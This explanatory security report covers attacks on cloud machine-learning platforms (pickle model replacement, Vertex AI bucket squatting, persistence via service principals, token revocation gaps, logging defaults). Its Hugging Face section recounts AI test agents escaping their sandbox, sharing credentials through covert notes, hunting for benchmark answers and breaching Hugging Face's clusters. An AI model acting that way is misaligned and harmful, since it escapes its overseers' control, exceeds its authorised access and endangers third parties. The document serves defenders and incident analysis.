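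Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data that somebody could have tampered with, but many people still use the format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. These figures cover popular public models, so the share among companies' private models could be quite different.

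### Replacing a model in storage

The X-Force Red testers used write access to storage and a pickle file to get a command line on SageMaker. Their stolen AWS keys gave them full access to S3 but only let them read SageMaker's records. They took the model they had already copied from SageMaker, replaced a pickle file in it with one that contained their own code, and uploaded the package to the model's original location. The stolen account had no permission to deploy models in SageMaker, but when somebody else deployed this one, the code gave the testers control of a command line on the serving endpoint.

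On Azure, the testers used the phished data scientist's token to replace a model's files in the workspace's datastore. When the model was deployed, they again got a command line on the endpoint.

In both demonstrations, the malicious file replaced the working one, and a victim would probably notice when the model stopped giving sensible answers. Hawkins notes that an attacker could instead add code to the existing model. An intruder on the endpoint of the bank's fraud model might then read the details of each payment as it arrived, or change the model's verdicts. They could also try to use the endpoint's identity elsewhere in the cloud.

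A fraudster who only wants to change the verdicts could upload a model that works normally except that it approves payments to certain accounts. This doesn't require running code on the endpoint, so it would work with any file format.

### An upload that went to a stranger's bucket

The X-Force testers had permission to write to the victim's storage. In *Pickle in the Middle*, the attacker needed no credentials in the victim's project, because the victim wrote to the attacker's storage. Any Google Cloud customer who knew the victim's project ID, which outsiders can often find, could have carried out the attack.

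The flaw was in Google's Python software development kit (SDK) for Vertex AI, the library that developers use to work with the platform from their own code. When a developer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the SDK made up a name from the project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so only one customer can have each name. The SDK checked whether the bucket existed, but not who owned it. Hadad's attack took advantage of this:

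1. The attacker worked out the name and created the bucket first, with settings that let other Google Cloud users read it and add files.
2. The victim uploaded a model in the ordinary way, and the SDK sent it to the attacker's bucket.
3. An automatic program in the attacker's project replaced the model about 1.4 seconds after the upload.
4. About a second later, Google's service agent collected the replacement for the victim's model registry.
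5. The victim deployed the model, and the attacker's code ran as the serving container loaded it.

The attack worked only if the victim relied on the default bucket name and that bucket didn't yet exist in that region. This would be common in a new project, but much less so in one that had used Vertex AI for years.

The code sent the attacker a token for the prediction account in the project that Google manages for the customer. With it, Hadad could read models from other deployments there, including a complete one with its trained weights, and list the names of the customer's BigQuery tables. In *ModeLeak* (2024), Unit 42 had also read other deployed models using a prediction account. Google reportedly fixed that problem, but the fix evidently didn't block every way to reach the models.

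Unit 42 reported the SDK flaw on March 5, 2026, after confirming it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest at the time. Google fixed it in two stages. Version 1.144.0, released on March 31, added a random value to the bucket name, which made the name impractical to guess. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added a check that the bucket belonged to the right project. The SDK runs on the customer's side, so customers have to update every installed copy, including those in notebooks and automated pipelines. Unit 42 saw no real attacks that used the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

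Google had already fixed a very similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs. In *Kicking the Bucket*, an article for the security company Focal Security, Amiad describes how an attacker could claim the default bucket and put malicious pickle files in it. The code in those files would run when an engineer loaded the experiment in a notebook or on their own computer. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the flaw as affecting SDK versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. The default bucket name followed the same pattern in both cases, so Google seems to have corrected the mistake in one part of the SDK and left it in another.

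### Which defences would have worked?

Four defences are relevant to these attacks: model formats that hold only data, signatures, checks on who owns a bucket, and copies that nobody can change. Judging by how each attack worked, no single defence would have stopped them all.

| Attack | Data-only format | Signature checked before use | Ownership check | Unchangeable copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks (NetSPI) | No | Impractical while people are editing | No | Only for scheduled runs |
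| Pipeline scripts (Orca) | No | Yes | No | Yes, as in Microsoft's change |
| Model replacement (X-Force Red) | Stops the code, but not the replacement | Yes, if the attacker can't sign | No | Yes, if made before the replacement |
| *Pickle in the Middle* | Stops the code, but not the replacement | Yes, if the customer signs before uploading | Yes, as in Google's second fix | No |

Data-only formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store a model's numbers without instructions to call functions. They can't protect scripts and notebooks, which have to contain code.

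Safer model formats and loading settings can still let a model run code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested settings that developers promoted as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that allowed this. Some were in the "safe mode" that Keras, a popular machine-learning library, offers for loading models from a data-based format. Models with unusual designs may also come with separate Python files. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed about 45,000 public repositories that contained such custom code. If a company's software trusts those files, an intruder who can change them can run code without altering the model's weights.

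Companies that can't give up pickle can use a restricted loader, which allows only approved functions, or scan files before loading them. Both can reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a restricted loader, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in PickleBall's own evaluation. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless models in one of their tests. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones, though on a benchmark they built themselves. A scan before the upload would have missed the attack in *Pickle in the Middle*, because the attacker hadn't yet replaced the file.

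**Signatures.** The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the files and that they are unchanged.

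*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking the signature just before loading. If the bank signed its fraud model only on the day of deployment, it might sign an intruder's replacement. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, which protects people who download them but doesn't reveal tampering between training and publication. Even an early signature doesn't help if the intruder controls the training job, because the bank would then sign a model that was malicious from the start.

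The attacker also mustn't be able to create a valid signature. AWS's SageMaker SDK already signed some model files, but it used the same secret key to create and check signatures. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), a bulletin from May, disclosed that anyone with permission to view a model's description could read the key. Anyone who could also write to the model's files could sign a malicious replacement and run code on the endpoint. The credentials in X-Force's SageMaker test had both permissions. The bulletin also covers a component that loaded model files without checking any signature.

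The SDK has exposed signing keys in other places too. NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an earlier version exposed the key in descriptions of training jobs. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) disclosed that pipeline definitions had also exposed a signing key, which could let one user run code in another's pipeline. AWS fixed this in version 3 of the SDK by using a private key that stays with the signer and a public key that can only check signatures. Customers also have to update their existing pipeline definitions and rebuild models affected by the May flaw, because both may still contain the old keys.

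**Ownership checks** stop an outsider who claims a predictable bucket name, as in the attacks on Vertex AI Experiments. They take little effort and are unlikely to inconvenience anyone, but they don't stop an intruder who uses a stolen login to write to the victim's own bucket. Developers can get much the same protection by specifying a bucket they control whenever they upload a model.

Orca recommends using storage settings that prevent changes to important scripts, and keeping old versions so that owners can undo unauthorised edits. The bank could protect registered models in the same way, since it has little reason to change them after registration. A thief with full control of the storage account might be able to remove some of these protections, so a different account should manage them.

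Old versions help the bank recover, but they don't stop a job from running a malicious file before then. A protected copy also doesn't help if the file was already malicious when it was copied. In *Pickle in the Middle*, the attacker controlled the bucket's settings and replaced the model before Google's service read it, so a copy made at that point would have preserved the malicious version.

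## How do attackers keep access through service principals and other machine identities?

When a company discovers a stolen login, it usually changes the password, and an intruder who had only that login may well lose access within a couple of hours. But if the intruder has also taken over a service principal, such as the one that runs the company's nightly retraining script, they can keep signing in with its credentials, which don't depend on anyone's password.

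### Why machine identities are good for hiding in

Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities* lists three ways machine identities differ from user accounts: they can't perform multi-factor authentication, they often have no formal lifecycle, and they need to store their secrets somewhere. Managed identities address only the third problem, by having Azure store the secret.

An employee might notice and report a login prompt that they didn't cause, but a script has nobody watching for one. A service principal may also remain after its project ends because nobody is responsible for deleting it, whereas somebody normally closes an employee's account when they leave.

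The volume of automated activity also helps an intruder. In *TIPS*, Bulut, Tamersoy and colleagues (2024) studied about three months of activity by 93 applications in Microsoft's cloud. Some had signed in more than 200,000 times, or roughly once every 40 seconds, so a few extra sign-ins a day would be easy to miss. Of the 61 harmless applications, 45 had still done something suspicious enough to need an analyst's attention, such as repeatedly failing to get access. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, chose the applications to test their own detection system, so these proportions may not be typical.

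Automation can help defenders too. If a script always signs in from one address at 2 a.m., a sign-in from somewhere else at noon is suspicious. A later section covers how well defenders can use such patterns.

### How intruders prepare a way back in

An application in Entra can have several secrets at once, so an intruder with permission to manage the bank's retraining application can add their own. The script keeps using the original secret, so nothing breaks. If the bank later replaces the original, the intruder's secret still works.

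An intruder can also make the application trust an outside identity provider, a separate system that verifies the identity of people or software. Companies do this legitimately, for example to let an outside service deploy their code without a stored password. An intruder who controls an account with the trusted provider can exchange that account's tokens for the application's tokens. *Persisting on Entra ID applications and User Managed Identities with Federated Credentials* describes this as a third way to sign in as an application, alongside secrets and certificates.

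The same method works on user-assigned managed identities, which normally work only inside Azure. Microsoft allows up to 20 of these trust relationships for each application or user-assigned identity, and an application's owner can add them without being an administrator of the whole directory. A company that checks only for unfamiliar secrets and certificates would miss an added trust relationship.

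AI services can have trust relationships as well. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how a customer can make OpenAI's platform accept tokens from an Azure managed identity. This is safer than leaving an API key in a script, but after an intrusion the customer has to check these trust settings as well as its keys.

Sometimes an intruder doesn't need to add anything, because an old identity still has powerful permissions. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, a user-assigned identity exists until somebody deletes it manually, even if no machine uses it. Anyone with permission to assign the identity can attach it to a machine where they can run code, and then use all its permissions. If the bank gave such an identity access to the payment records for a project that ended two years ago, an intruder could still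 use it.

The last method is to keep code running on a machine that has a managed identity and request a new token whenever the old one expires. This creates no new secret or trust relationship for an administrator to find. However, the intruder can't get new tokens if somebody deletes the machine or removes the code.

### A certificate that worked outside the machine

In Azure Machine Learning, Surana and Fiser found a way around that last limitation. In laboratory tests, they copied the certificate and private key from a compute instance. With these, they could fetch the workspace's storage key and could also fetch access tokens for the instance's managed identity from a computer outside Azure.

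Azure normally issues such tokens only to code on the machine itself. The researchers copied the request that the compute instance's identity program sends, but Azure rejected it when they sent the copy from outside the instance. Another program, which connected the instance to the workspace's file share, used the same certificate with a different type of request. Azure accepted that type from anywhere, and the researchers found they could also use it to request identity tokens.

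They then compared the sign-in logs from a legitimate request and a malicious one. Both logs showed the managed identity signing in and differed only in three identifiers that change with each sign-in. At the time, the logs for managed identities contained no IP addresses, so an investigator couldn't have seen that one request came from outside.

The certificate was valid for two years after the compute instance was created. The researchers found no way for customers to replace it, so customers could cancel it only by deleting the instance. By contrast, Azure renews a managed identity's own credential after 45 days, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*.

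Trend Micro reported the flaw in April 2023. In July, Microsoft said it would release a fix within 30 to 45 days, but the attack still worked when the researchers were preparing a talk for the Black Hat security conference in August. They left out the details at Microsoft's request. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2024, so the certificate no longer works outside the compute instance.

The flaw could have let an attacker turn a few minutes on a compute instance into two years of access that looked normal in the logs. Microsoft's low severity rating is partly understandable because the attacker had to get into the instance first and could already obtain tokens there. The researchers had also found a similar problem in Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs on demand.

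### Midnight Blizzard

Intruders have used application identities to stay inside a real company, although the best-known case was not an attack on a machine-learning platform. On January 19, 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had got into its corporate systems. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. A fuller account from Microsoft (2024), published six days later, describes what the group did:

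1. It tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out, and got into an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication.
2. It used that account to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created more applications, along with a new user account to approve their access.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to mailboxes.
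5. It signed in as the new applications and targeted Microsoft employees' email.

By the fourth step, changing the test account's password would have achieved little. Microsoft points out that attackers who misuse applications this way can keep their access even if they lose the account they started with. The old application mattered as much as the weak password, because without its leftover permissions the group would have been confined to a test environment.

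An intruder who found a forgotten application with access to an Azure Machine Learning workspace's storage could follow much the same steps to reach models instead of email.

### What ends access, and how long it can last afterwards

Cancelling a credential normally stops anyone from using it to get new tokens. The tokens they already have may keep working for a while.

| Credential | What ends it | How long access may last afterwards |
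|---|---|---|
| Password (Entra) | Changing or resetting it | Usually up to 90 minutes; much longer if a refresh token survives the change |
| Refresh token (Entra) | An administrator revoking all the user's refresh tokens, or 90 days without use | Usually up to 90 minutes, until the last access token expires |
| Access token (Entra) | Expiry, or early revocation on the few services that support it | None after expiry; up to about 15 minutes after early revocation |
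| API key (Google) | Deleting it | 8 to 23 minutes in tests; about 1 minute for newer Gemini keys |
| Access key (AWS) | Deactivating or deleting it | Up to 36 hours, through temporary credentials already obtained with it |
| Service principal's secret | Deleting it | Usually up to 90 minutes; indefinitely if the intruder has added another secret or trust relationship |
| Managed identity | Removing its permissions, or deleting it | Up to about 24 hours if its permissions came from a group |

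When a user changes their password, Entra revokes the refresh tokens that came from signing in with the old one. Microsoft lists two kinds of refresh token that survive: those from a passwordless login, such as one with a security key, and those issued to applications that can keep their own secret, such as a website's server. Both kinds also survive when an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but a reset in the Entra admin center revokes them.

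Revoking all of a user's refresh tokens avoids this problem. Revocation is important because Entra sets no maximum age for most refresh tokens. Microsoft says they expire after 90 days without use, so a thief who keeps using one could keep it indefinitely. In an emergency, Microsoft advises administrators to disable the account as well. If another company's application has already opened a session for the user, only that application can end it.

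Entra's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Some services support continuous access evaluation, which lets them reject a token earlier when Entra notifies them of an event such as a password change or a disabled account. Microsoft warns that this can take up to 15 minutes.

Most of Microsoft's services don't seem to support it. In Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the security company ERNW tested 740 of them and found support in 33. It found none in Azure's storage, its key vaults or Azure Resource Manager, which handles control-plane requests. A stolen token for any of these three, which an intruder on Azure Machine Learning would want most, probably works until it expires.

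Early revocation can also give a thief more time if nobody notices the theft. Tokens that support it can last up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes, because Entra is expected to cancel them if anything goes wrong. ERNW found such long-lived tokens on only seven of the 33 services. A thief with a refresh token can avoid early revocation by requesting ordinary access tokens, because the program making the request chooses which kind it gets.

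Machine identities get less protection than user accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, early revocation applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's directory and office services, from applications whose developers have opted in. Disabling or deleting the service principal triggers revocation, as does a high risk rating. An administrator who suspects an application can also trigger it by marking the application as compromised, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Deleting a secret is not a listed trigger, so a company that only replaces a stolen secret doesn't get early revocation.

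Managed identity tokens can't be revoked before they expire. Azure caches them for around 24 hours, and customers can't force it to fetch new ones. If an identity gets its permissions from a group, the token records the membership, so removing the identity from the group may take hours to take effect. Microsoft recommends granting permissions directly to the identity when changes need to apply quickly.

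In ten trials for the security company Aikido, described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon found that deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, because the deletion reached some of Google's servers later than others. During that time, a thief could still download files that the victim had uploaded to Gemini. Google closed the report as "won't fix". But its service account keys stopped working about five seconds after deletion, so a shorter delay is possible.

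Deleting a Google Cloud service account key doesn't cancel access tokens already obtained with it, according to Google's reference page for the operation, *Method*. AWS has the same problem, because a thief can use a stolen access key to obtain temporary credentials. In *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an old post that AWS still publishes, Kruse writes that these credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours and warns that replacing the key doesn't end them.

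*How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation*, by the incident-response firm CrowdStrike, describes real intrusions in which attackers used stolen keys to open sessions that stayed active after the keys were deactivated. CrowdStrike advises victims to attach a deny-all policy to the compromised user.

An administrator can revoke all of an execution role's current sessions at once. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this blocks credentials issued up to about 30 seconds after the administrator acts, but not those issued later. An intruder who still has code running in a SageMaker notebook could therefore wait half a minute and get new credentials, so the victim also has to stop the notebook or remove the code.

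## What happened when Hugging Face was breached in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing used leaked user tokens to get into Hugging Face, then collected credentials for its clusters, private network and source code. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. This is the best-documented real intrusion into an AI platform, because Hugging Face and OpenAI, the company responsible, have both published long accounts of it.

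### How a test led to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unnamed research model, which it had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

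The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck often looked for the solutions instead, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They got out of the test environment by exploiting a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left notes for each other on the same package service. Roughly 700 of them coordinated their work, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). An agent that found a credential could post it for all the others, including those that started later.

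### From leaked tokens to a server's secrets

The agents began with things that other people had left exposed. On July 9, they found a login for an account at a storage service in a public archive of pasted text, and they used the account to store stolen credentials and data. They also took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and they used it as their base for the attack. Modal says that its own platform wasn't compromised. OpenAI has reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

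On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens had ordinary write access, so anyone who held one could publish a dataset from the owner's account. Hugging Face's machines process the datasets users publish, which gave the agents a way into the company's systems.

At 04:35 UTC on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing. Three minutes later, a worker (a program that processes datasets) returned its environment variables, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' message board, though the agents hadn't yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines.

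That afternoon, they used a second flaw in the same software to run code on a worker. They eventually did the same on 41 workers.

### What each stolen credential opened

Code on the workers could get temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service. These credentials belonged to the node, the cluster machine running the worker. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol used them to read information about that node, but the cluster rejected its requests to list other resources or read stored secrets.

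An agent using the research model got further. Through a worker's access, it got into a more privileged program on the same node, which gave it full control of the machine. The agents also found secrets that Hugging Face kept in its clusters for other software to use. Several of these gave access to systems unrelated to datasets.

| Stolen credential | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
| Connector for managing access to clusters | Listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and got administrator-level access |
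| Key for signing identity tokens | Forged tokens, one of which let them download a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| Key to the company's private network | Connected the application on Modal to that network |
| Key to the code repositories | Downloaded private source code and proposed a change to it |
| Messaging tokens | Got into the company's messaging platform |

A setup mistake had put the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that this credential gave the agents administrator access to several internal clusters. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and the creation of a highly privileged container in another. The accounts may differ because noze describes what the credential allowed and OpenAI describes what the agents did with it. Either way, the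 agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

With the signing key, the agents could make new tokens at will instead of stealing them, because a service that checks signatures accepts any unexpired token with a valid signature. To stop this, Hugging Face had to stop trusting the key as well as revoke the stolen tokens.

Downloading Hugging Face's source code required both a repository key and access to the company's network. The clusters' secrets included the repository key and a key to the network, and the agents found the two 46 minutes apart. A day later, they used both to download four private repositories.

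Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 of the agents' operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, Dubach reports, but the agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys. Blocking an operation does little to slow an automated intruder, because it can immediately try something else. The agents also opened a draft proposal to change Hugging Face's source code, which set off the company's automated tests. The proposal was never merged, so the change didn't reach any released software.

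### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The security writer Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. They worked partly from the agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face had retrieved from the application on Modal while stopping the intrusion. The agents may have done other things that left no surviving record.

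The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. By noze's daily figures, they took 4,914 of the recorded actions before July 11, the day they got in. They took another 7,677 that day, or one every 11 seconds on average.

Hugging Face found no customer content that the agents had opened, except in five datasets. The names and files of these datasets suggested that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. OpenAI says the agents also uploaded some private data back to Hugging Face, where it was publicly accessible. In one case, they encrypted a 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset.

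The agents also read an internal database and records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed the database or copied it in bulk. Its published packages and container images matched the expected versions, and it found no tampering with customers' public models, datasets or applications.

These findings are reassuring about what users downloaded during the attack, but the agents still had the power to do harm because the code-repository credential allowed changes. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches (separate lines of development). But OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. Both could be true if the review looked only at what remained in the repositories.

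The agents were looking for test answers and mostly took things that might help them find some. A criminal with the same credentials could have targeted customers' private models or sold the keys. The forged token that opened one user's private file suggests that other users were at risk too.

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved, though outsiders have examined parts of it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines more than 500 files that the agents had left in public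 repositories.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, this system revealed the intrusion by connecting several suspicious signals.

According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems gave the alerts too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time. Much of the intrusion took place over the weekend of July 11 and 12. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't always happen before.

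The agents' traffic was also hard to recognise. They sent commands through paste sites, public Hugging Face datasets and other legitimate services, which a company has little reason to block, rather than through a server of their own. They also encoded their messages, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the messages. If Hugging Face had relied on that search to decide which credentials to revoke, it could have left most of the stolen ones working. The security company Elastic has since matched detection rules to the stages of the attack. The next section covers how well such rules work.

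Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before Hugging Face noticed the problem. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, but the staff on call let the test continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline and blocked the known flaws. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

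The stolen credentials connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents in its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account the agents had been using and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Until then, Hugging Face hadn't known whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

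By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

### Revoking the credentials

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised nodes, which removed the agents' code. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken and began replacing others as a precaution. This was sensible because investigators can rarely be sure they have found every stolen secret. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

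According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked containers throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service. If it had done so earlier, the agents couldn't have obtained the nodes' credentials that way, but they would still have had the secrets in the workers' environment variables.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them encoded, so Hugging Face wanted AI models to do much of the work. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and stolen material. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

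Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of days.

The refusals are understandable, because it's hard to tell from a working attack and a request to explain it whether the sender is investigating an intrusion or planning one. An attacker could also claim to be an investigator. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards. It advises preparing for an attack by choosing and testing a model that can run in-house.

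The models that carried out the attack belonged to one of the big AI companies, which had turned off some of their safeguards. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face guessed instead that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model or used an unrestricted one that anyone could download. It also complained that usage policies restricted its own investigators but not the attacker.

### What was new about the attack

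OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents chose their own targets and methods, without a person approving each step. But as Dubach points out, people had set the goal and supplied the tools and computing power, so the attack was only partly autonomous.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was fairly cautious and mainly trying to find out what it could do.

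AI agents had taken part in intrusions before the Hugging Face breach. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a May 2026 intrusion, recorded by Sysdig, in which an attacker broke into a public notebook server and took two cloud credentials. An AI agent apparently handled everything after the break-in, and the attacker had copied a database within an hour. Soon after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had got into three organisations' production systems during misconfigured tests, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. The models used some basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

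Much of what the agents exploited at Hugging Face was ordinary. People had left tokens in a public dataset, workers held secrets that could be extracted, and a connector had far more permissions than it needed. noze concludes that identities mattered more than software flaws. That fairly explains how far the agents got, but they needed flaws in the dataset processing to get in.

Delinea, which sells identity management products, argues that the real change is how easily an attacker can now find a series of weaknesses that leads to something valuable. A human intruder might have found the same keys, but would probably have needed longer to test them all and work out how to combine them. Hundreds of agents could try many routes at once and share whatever worked.

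OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its models are much less likely to attack other systems by accident in normal use. With the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to do so during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. This offers little protection against someone who wants a model to attack, since they would give it different instructions.

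## Which records reveal these attacks, and how well do detection rules work?

To recognise a model theft from a combination of ordinary-looking requests, a defender needs a record of each request. The theft itself happens when someone reads the model's files, but none of the three big clouds logs those reads by default.

### What each platform records

Azure Machine Learning produces two main kinds of log. The activity log covers operations such as creating a resource or starting a virtual machine, and Microsoft collects it automatically. Resource logs cover what happens inside the workspace, but Azure doesn't keep them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies what to save and where. Microsoft's *AmlModelsEvent* describes a resource log that records when somebody reads, creates or deletes a model and which identity did it.

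The model's files are in a storage account, which has separate logs. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025), a Microsoft guide for investigators, warns that these logs are also off by default. Customers don't need a special licence to turn them on, but they pay for the amount of data they collect and keep.

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records most control-plane requests by default as management events, including requests to list SageMaker models. AWS will also deliver one continuing copy of these events to the customer's own S3 bucket, charging only for the storage. Reads and writes of individual files in S3 are data events, which CloudTrail has long recorded only if the customer asks and pays for them.

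Google Cloud always records administrative changes. Its Data Access logs, which cover listing models and reading files, have long been off by default for most services, with BigQuery the main exception.

| Action | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Entra sign-in logs; on | CloudTrail for console logins; on. An access key has no separate login | Login audit log; on | Web server's access log, if the owner keeps one |
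| Token request by a job | Entra sign-in logs, when Azure fetches a new token | CloudTrail shows the service taking on the role, but not each request to the metadata service | Data Access log for impersonation; off. Nothing for the metadata service | Not applicable |
| Listing or opening a model's record | Workspace resource logs; not kept by default | CloudTrail management events; on | Data Access log; off | Access log |
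| Reading a file | Storage logs; off | CloudTrail data events; off | Data Access log; off | Access log if the file passes through MLflow; otherwise the storage service's logs |
| Replacing a file | Storage logs; off | CloudTrail data events; off | Data Access log; off | As for reading |

Defaults can change, and an administrator may have changed them already. A company can check by downloading a harmless file from its model storage and looking for the record.

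Cloud providers leave file-level logs off by default because the customer pays for the records, and a training job that reads a million images can produce a million of them. The bank could reduce the cost by logging only the storage that holds its finished models and payment records. It has to decide before an intrusion, because it can't recover log records it never kept.

An Azure customer without storage logs can still see how much data leaves a storage account. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists this measurement, which Azure collects automatically. The customer can break it down by minute, type of operation and whether the request used a key or a token. A large download might appear as a spike, but the measurement doesn't identify the file or the person. It also includes transfers within Azure, so an ordinary training job could hide the theft.

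### What a file-read record contains

When storage logging is on, Azure records each request's time, source address, file path and credential type. If the caller used an Entra token, the record also identifies the person or application.

Azure also stores a hash of the token. If a thief copies a data scientist's token and uses it elsewhere, the same hash should appear with two IP addresses. That would be good evidence of theft, although people who switch networks would produce the same pattern. A thief who uses a refresh token to get a new access token avoids the match.

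Keys are harder to trace, because the record shows only which of the storage account's two access keys the caller used. Anyone with a key can also create a shared access signature, a signed link that allows particular operations for a limited time. Azed and colleagues point out that Azure doesn't log the creation of an ordinary link like this, and that its use doesn't appear in the sign-in logs. An investigator who checks only the sign-in logs would therefore miss the theft.

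When someone uses a link, the storage logs record a hash of its signature, so an investigator can connect all the downloads made with that link even if they came from different addresses. Links created through an Entra identity are easier to trace, because the logs also record who requested the signing key.

The credential type recorded in the logs can also mislead investigators. When someone uses an account key in Azure Storage Explorer, a Microsoft program for browsing files, the logs show an account key for the first listing requests and then a shared access signature for the downloads. An investigator who reads only the download records might look for a leaked link when the thief has the key to the whole account.

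### X-Force's rules

A detection rule raises an alarm when it finds a particular pattern in the logs. Hawkins's conference slides list six published rules for Azure Machine Learning and three for SageMaker, along with search terms for MLflow. According to the slides, Hawkins does not work as a detection engineer.

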